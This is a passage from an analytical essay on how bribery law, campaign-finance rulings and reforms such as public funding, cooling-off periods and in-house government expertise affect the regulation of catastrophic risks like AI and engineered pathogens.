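The US Supreme Court has been narrowing anti-corruption law. Governor Bob McDonnell of Virginia and his wife accepted $175,000 in loans and gifts, including a Rolex, from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his nutritional supplement. The governor arranged meetings for him with officials. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the justices unanimously threw out the governor's conviction, holding that setting up a meeting, hosting an event or calling another official is not by itself an "official act". They had reason to worry about a broader definition, because politicians arrange meetings for constituents all the time. But Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that access is what donors most plausibly get for their money, and the ruling makes it harder to prosecute an official who sells it.

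*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned an Indiana mayor who received $13,000 from a truck dealer after his city bought $1.1 million of trucks from it. He said the money was a consulting fee. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the main federal bribery law for state and local officials covers payments agreed beforehand but not rewards for past decisions. The majority thought that states should decide which gifts to allow. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that the law's own words cover officials who intend to be "rewarded" (Howe, *Supreme Court limits scope of anti-bribery law*).

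The invented senator would still commit bribery if she agreed to block the bill on synthetic DNA for $100,000. If the company paid her afterwards, without any earlier agreement, she would commit a lesser crime with a maximum sentence of two years. A state legislator who took the same reward would not break the federal law at issue in *Snyder*, although state law might forbid it.

On 30 June 2026 the Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. In 2024 the limit for a Senate race was as high as $3.7 million, according to CBS News. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official acts, or the appearance of it, and not to prevent "undue influence". That standard excludes almost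 everything Lessig meant by dependence corruption, so Congress can't limit donations on that ground without a constitutional amendment or a different Court.

The practical effect may be smaller. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that the ruling left the limits on donations to candidates and parties in place. The ruling might also weaken single-industry super PACs a little, because a party that can spend freely on its own candidates can defend them against an attack.

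### Public money, cooling-off periods and in-house experts

If legislators can't limit private money, they can offer candidates public money instead. Congress set up public funding for presidential elections in 1974, and every major-party nominee accepted it for the general election from 1976 to 2004. The grants came with a spending limit. Barack Obama declined the grant in 2008 because he could raise far more privately, and the system has had little effect since.

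Under a scheme that began in 2017, Seattle sends each resident four $25 vouchers to give to local candidates, at a total cost of about $3 million a year. The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen estimated that the scheme increased the number of donors by about 350% and the number of candidates by 86%. It therefore seems to make candidates less dependent on rich donors, but it doesn't restrict spending by outside groups. In 2019 Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business PAC spending on the city's council elections, though most of the candidates the PAC backed lost.

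Arizona had a better answer to attack spending, which was to give publicly funded candidates extra money when opponents or outside groups outspent them. This would have blunted the kind of threat that AI super PACs now make. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 2011, ruling that it burdened the right to spend on elections. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) places that decision in a line of similar rulings. Public First gave Alex Bores much the same protection with private money, but only because its donors favored him.

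Cooling-off periods make officials wait before they lobby their former colleagues. Former senators must wait two years and their senior staff one. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, this raises the cost of rewarding an official with a job, but probably not by much. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that a connection to a serving senator was worth about $182,000 a year to a typical lobbyist. If the senator stays for ten more years, a one-year wait removes only a tenth of the connection's value. Longer bans would deter some competent people from entering government. The prospect of a private job doesn't always make officials lenient. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in court, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill.

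Wei and colleagues recommend building up technical expertise inside government and finding independent funding for AI research. Congress once had such expertise in the Office of Technology Assessment, which began work in 1974 and cost only about $22 million a year by the end. Critics called it slow and thought it duplicated other agencies, and a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. In 2023 Britain set up an institute to test advanced AI, with £100 million in initial funding. It hired researchers from the leading companies, who know where to look for problems but may share their former employers' assumptions. It also depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation, which they could withdraw to punish unwelcome findings.

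### Which rules suit a rare catastrophe?

Ordinary regulators learn from failure. Restaurant inspectors, for example, find out within days if a city's restaurants make people ill. An agency that guards against engineered pandemics may see one or none, so it has to learn from smaller events. Since 1979 the NRC has run a programme that estimates how close each incident at a reactor came to damaging the core. The hole at Davis-Besse scored high, although nobody was hurt. A regulator of AI or biology could do the same with near misses, but companies would have to report them, and they will be reluctant if each report brings a heavy fine.

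Penalties should also apply to lapses in safeguards, whether or not they lead to a disaster. A company that causes damage worth ten times its total value can pay at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make it careful. Brazil's audit method suits this purpose, because auditors can check safeguards as easily as accounts. Inspectors could place disguised orders with DNA companies and check that AI companies ran the tests they described.

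Governments most need in-house experts where the industry knows far more than they do, but those experts are also the most expensive to hire. AI companies, for example, can pay a good researcher several times a civil servant's salary. But a government needs only enough experts to notice when a company's safety argument is weak, and 50 of them at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year.

### General reform or one agency at a time?

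The reforms above differ widely in cost, speed and reach. Reformers with a limited budget have to choose between reducing political corruption in general and fixing the one agency or bill that matters most for a particular risk.

| Reform | Cost | Time before it had much effect | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission | Little new money | Separate agencies in about three months, new habits much later | One industry |
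| Brazil's audits | 10 to 30 weeks of one auditor's work per town | A few years | Federal money spent by municipalities |
| Seattle's vouchers | About $3 million a year | Two years from the vote | Candidates' own fundraising in one city |
| The FCPA | Investigators and prosecutors, plus companies' compliance costs | More than two decades | Foreign bribery in every industry |

By a rough calculation, vouchers would cost $2.4 billion per election if a tenth of the 240 million or so Americans who can vote each used $100. Suppose they raised the chance of passing each good safety rule by one percentage point. For the rule discussed earlier, which has a net benefit of $8 billion, that increase would be worth $80 million. Congress would have to consider 30 such rules per election for the vouchers to pay for themselves through safety alone. Spending $50 million on engineers and lawyers to get one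 such rule right would pay for itself if it raised that rule's chances by about 0.6 points.

This comparison is unfair to general reform, because vouchers would also affect taxes, health care and everything else Congress does, and they might be an excellent idea for those reasons. But someone mainly concerned with catastrophic risk should usually start with the particular agency or bill. Options include independent inspectors, published records of contacts with companies, and compensation for likely opponents, such as the free permits that Meng and Rode studied. Narrow reforms like these are also faster, which matters for AI, where a law that takes twenty years to work would probably come too late.

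Targeted reform has two weaknesses. Reformers have to know in advance which agency will matter, and few people in 2015 would have picked the committees that now decide on AI. Targeted reform can also fail if the wider system is corrupt enough. An honest inspector achieves little if a company can buy the legislature that sets her budget. In Ohio, for example, FirstEnergy's money helped choose the speaker of the House.

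A determined government can undo or suspend either kind of reform. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment within a year of a change in party control, and a single executive order paused enforcement of the FCPA 47 years after it became law.
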